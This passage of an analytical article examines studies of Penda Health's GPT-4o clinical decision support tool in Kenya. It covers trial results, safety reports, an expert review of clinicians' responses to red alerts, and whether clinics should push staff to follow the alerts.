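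In a survey, all 36 respondents in the AI group said the tool improved their care, and 75% said it did so substantially, although 21 of their colleagues didn't reply. The respondents' complaints resembled those about drug alerts. One clinician said the software turned red whenever they prescribed an injection, even after they had written that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another said it "keeps on changing the approach of management". A third wrote, "It improves quality but also can mislead."

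Patients did not clearly benefit. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients by phone eight days later. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients went elsewhere for help was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had come for medicine and got it.

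### Twelve safety reports and two deaths

Penda's staff can file a report whenever they think a patient was harmed or nearly harmed. They filed 12 during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about those in the comparison group. Reviewers then looked at what the software had advised or would have advised.

| What the reviewers concluded | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
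| The software's warning could have prevented or reduced the harm | 3 | 3 |
| The software gave no useful warning | 3 | – |
| The notes were too incomplete for it to help | 1 | 2 |

Each group had one death, both counted in the first row. In the AI group, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. In the comparison group, a young adult had chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but these were not shown to the clinician.

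Nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw an alert. The death happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. Korom and colleagues nonetheless cite the reports as showing that clinicians "ignored critical alerts in some cases". In this case, it is just as likely that the software failed to display its warning.

Hindsight affects both cases. Nearly half of all visits started with a red result, so reviewers looking back at any six patients who came to harm should expect to find red alerts for about three, even if the alerts were useless. These two cases are more convincing because the advice addressed the patient's actual danger. But a clinician who sees a red alert at every second visit cannot easily tell that this one concerns a child who could die.

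The reports also include three failures of the software. It gave no safer alternative when a clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and overlooked a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. Reviewers found no case in which the software's advice caused harm. This is weak evidence of safety, because there were only 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits and they covered only the cases that staff noticed. The physicians who searched 1,469 records of the first version for harmful advice found it in 115.

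### A randomised trial

A trial that measured patients' health began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and expert reviewers judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Most of the researchers came from outside Penda, and none of the listed authors works for OpenAI.

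Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The adjusted result points the opposite way from the raw one, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose failures are twice as common at one clinic as at another, 4% against 2%, and the tool cuts them by a quarter at both. If clinicians with the tool see 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, while those without it see 1,000 and 3,000, the overall failure rate will be 2.6%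 with the tool and 2.5% without it. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, and the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so the finding depends on the adjustment being right.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible and could be worth the average cost of running the model, 4 US cents a patient. The trial was too small to show an effect on deaths or hospital admissions. There were only 33 of these in total, and detecting a modest difference in events that rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

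As in the first study, the notes improved. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) when the clinician had the tool. Yet clinicians did no better on specific conditions checked separately. Those with the tool correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for 42% of feverish patients, compared with 46% for those without it. They diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% without the tool. Neither difference is statistically significant, and some of these groups were small, but one would expect this pattern if the tool improved clinicians' notes more than their care.

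Antibiotic costs did fall, by an average of 15 cents per patient. Clinicians may have prescribed fewer courses overall or chosen cheaper drugs.

The trial may have understated what the tool can do. Clinicians who had it could share what they learned with colleagues in the same clinic who were in the comparison group. Some of the comparison group may also have used the tool in the first study, until a few days before the trial, and kept the habits they had picked up. A configuration error gave some of the comparison group access for a while. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so there may have been less to improve than in an ordinary clinic. GPT-4o is now an old model, which is why Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for its time.

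Another difference matters more for the question of refusal. In the trial, nobody offered clinicians incentives to follow the advice or required them to.

### Were they wrong to ignore the red alerts?

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 918 (92%) as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts completely and 573 partly, and did not follow 232. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to be unjustified.

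That figure is easy to misread as the share of refusals that were wrong. It covers every response, including partial and full acceptance.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed completely | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **284** | **716** |

Two-thirds of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who took some of the advice. The panel thought 92% of outright refusals were unjustified, which is worse than the headline figure. By the definition used for drug alerts, only 18 of the 232 overrides (8%) were appropriate, whereas reviewers in the Seoul emergency department accepted nearly all overrides.

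Clinicians could sometimes spot bad advice. They refused 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts (40%) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). But they fully accepted 9 of the unsafe alerts (21%), about the same rate as for safe ones (20%). If they had weighed each recommendation carefully, they should have fully accepted unsafe advice less often. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some clinicians accepted advice out of habit, just as others refused it out of habit.

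The panel may have judged the refusals too harshly. A recommendation can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. If an alert advises asking three more questions about a cough that has almost cleared, the advice is safe, but ignoring it is usually harmless too. The panel made little allowance for this, since it called at most 18 of the 206 refusals of safe advice justified. It also worked from the written record, while the clinician could see the patient and may have had others waiting.

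The trial's main result also suggests that many of these refusals did no lasting damage. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients, while clinicians declined just over a fifth of the red alerts in the panel's sample for no reason the panel accepted. Either most of the neglected advice made no difference within 14 days, or patients recovered anyway, as people with coughs and stomach upsets usually do. This doesn't excuse refusing advice about an infant who needs oxygen. The 214 unjustified refusals were departures from good practice, but the number of patients they harmed is unknown.

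### Should clinics push people to comply?

Penda's coaching rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts whether or not the alerts were right, so correctly rejecting a bad recommendation counted against a clinician as much as ignoring a good one. On plausible assumptions, pushing clinicians to follow alerts indiscriminately would still have been worthwhile in the trial's sample. If it had persuaded them to follow a random half of the alerts they refused, they would have followed 103 more safe recommendations and 8 or 9 more unsafe ones. That would do more good than harm unless the average unsafe recommendation is more than 12 times as harmful as the average safe one is helpful.

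The ratio may be less reassuring than it looks. If most of the safe advice concerns details that make no difference to the patient, its average benefit could be tiny, and the harm from one bad prescription could outweigh the benefit of many extra questions. The balance would also change with every new model, and a clinic that had spent a year teaching its staff to trust the old one might not notice if the next was worse.

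Penda could keep the coaching and change the score. Each month, a few physicians could review a sample of every clinician's red alerts, including those the clinician had followed, and mark each of the clinician's responses as right or wrong. Clinicians would then get credit for overriding an unsafe recommendation. This takes more work than counting alerts by colour, but the sample need not be large, and clinicians would learn from the feedback which alerts to trust.

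Nobody has yet tested the coaching separately from the software. Penda could give AI Consult to everyone and randomly choose which clinicians to coach, with reviewers who don't know which clinicians were coached. If coached clinicians followed more good advice but no more bad advice, the coaching would have improved their judgement, whereas an increase in both would mean it had only made them more obedient.
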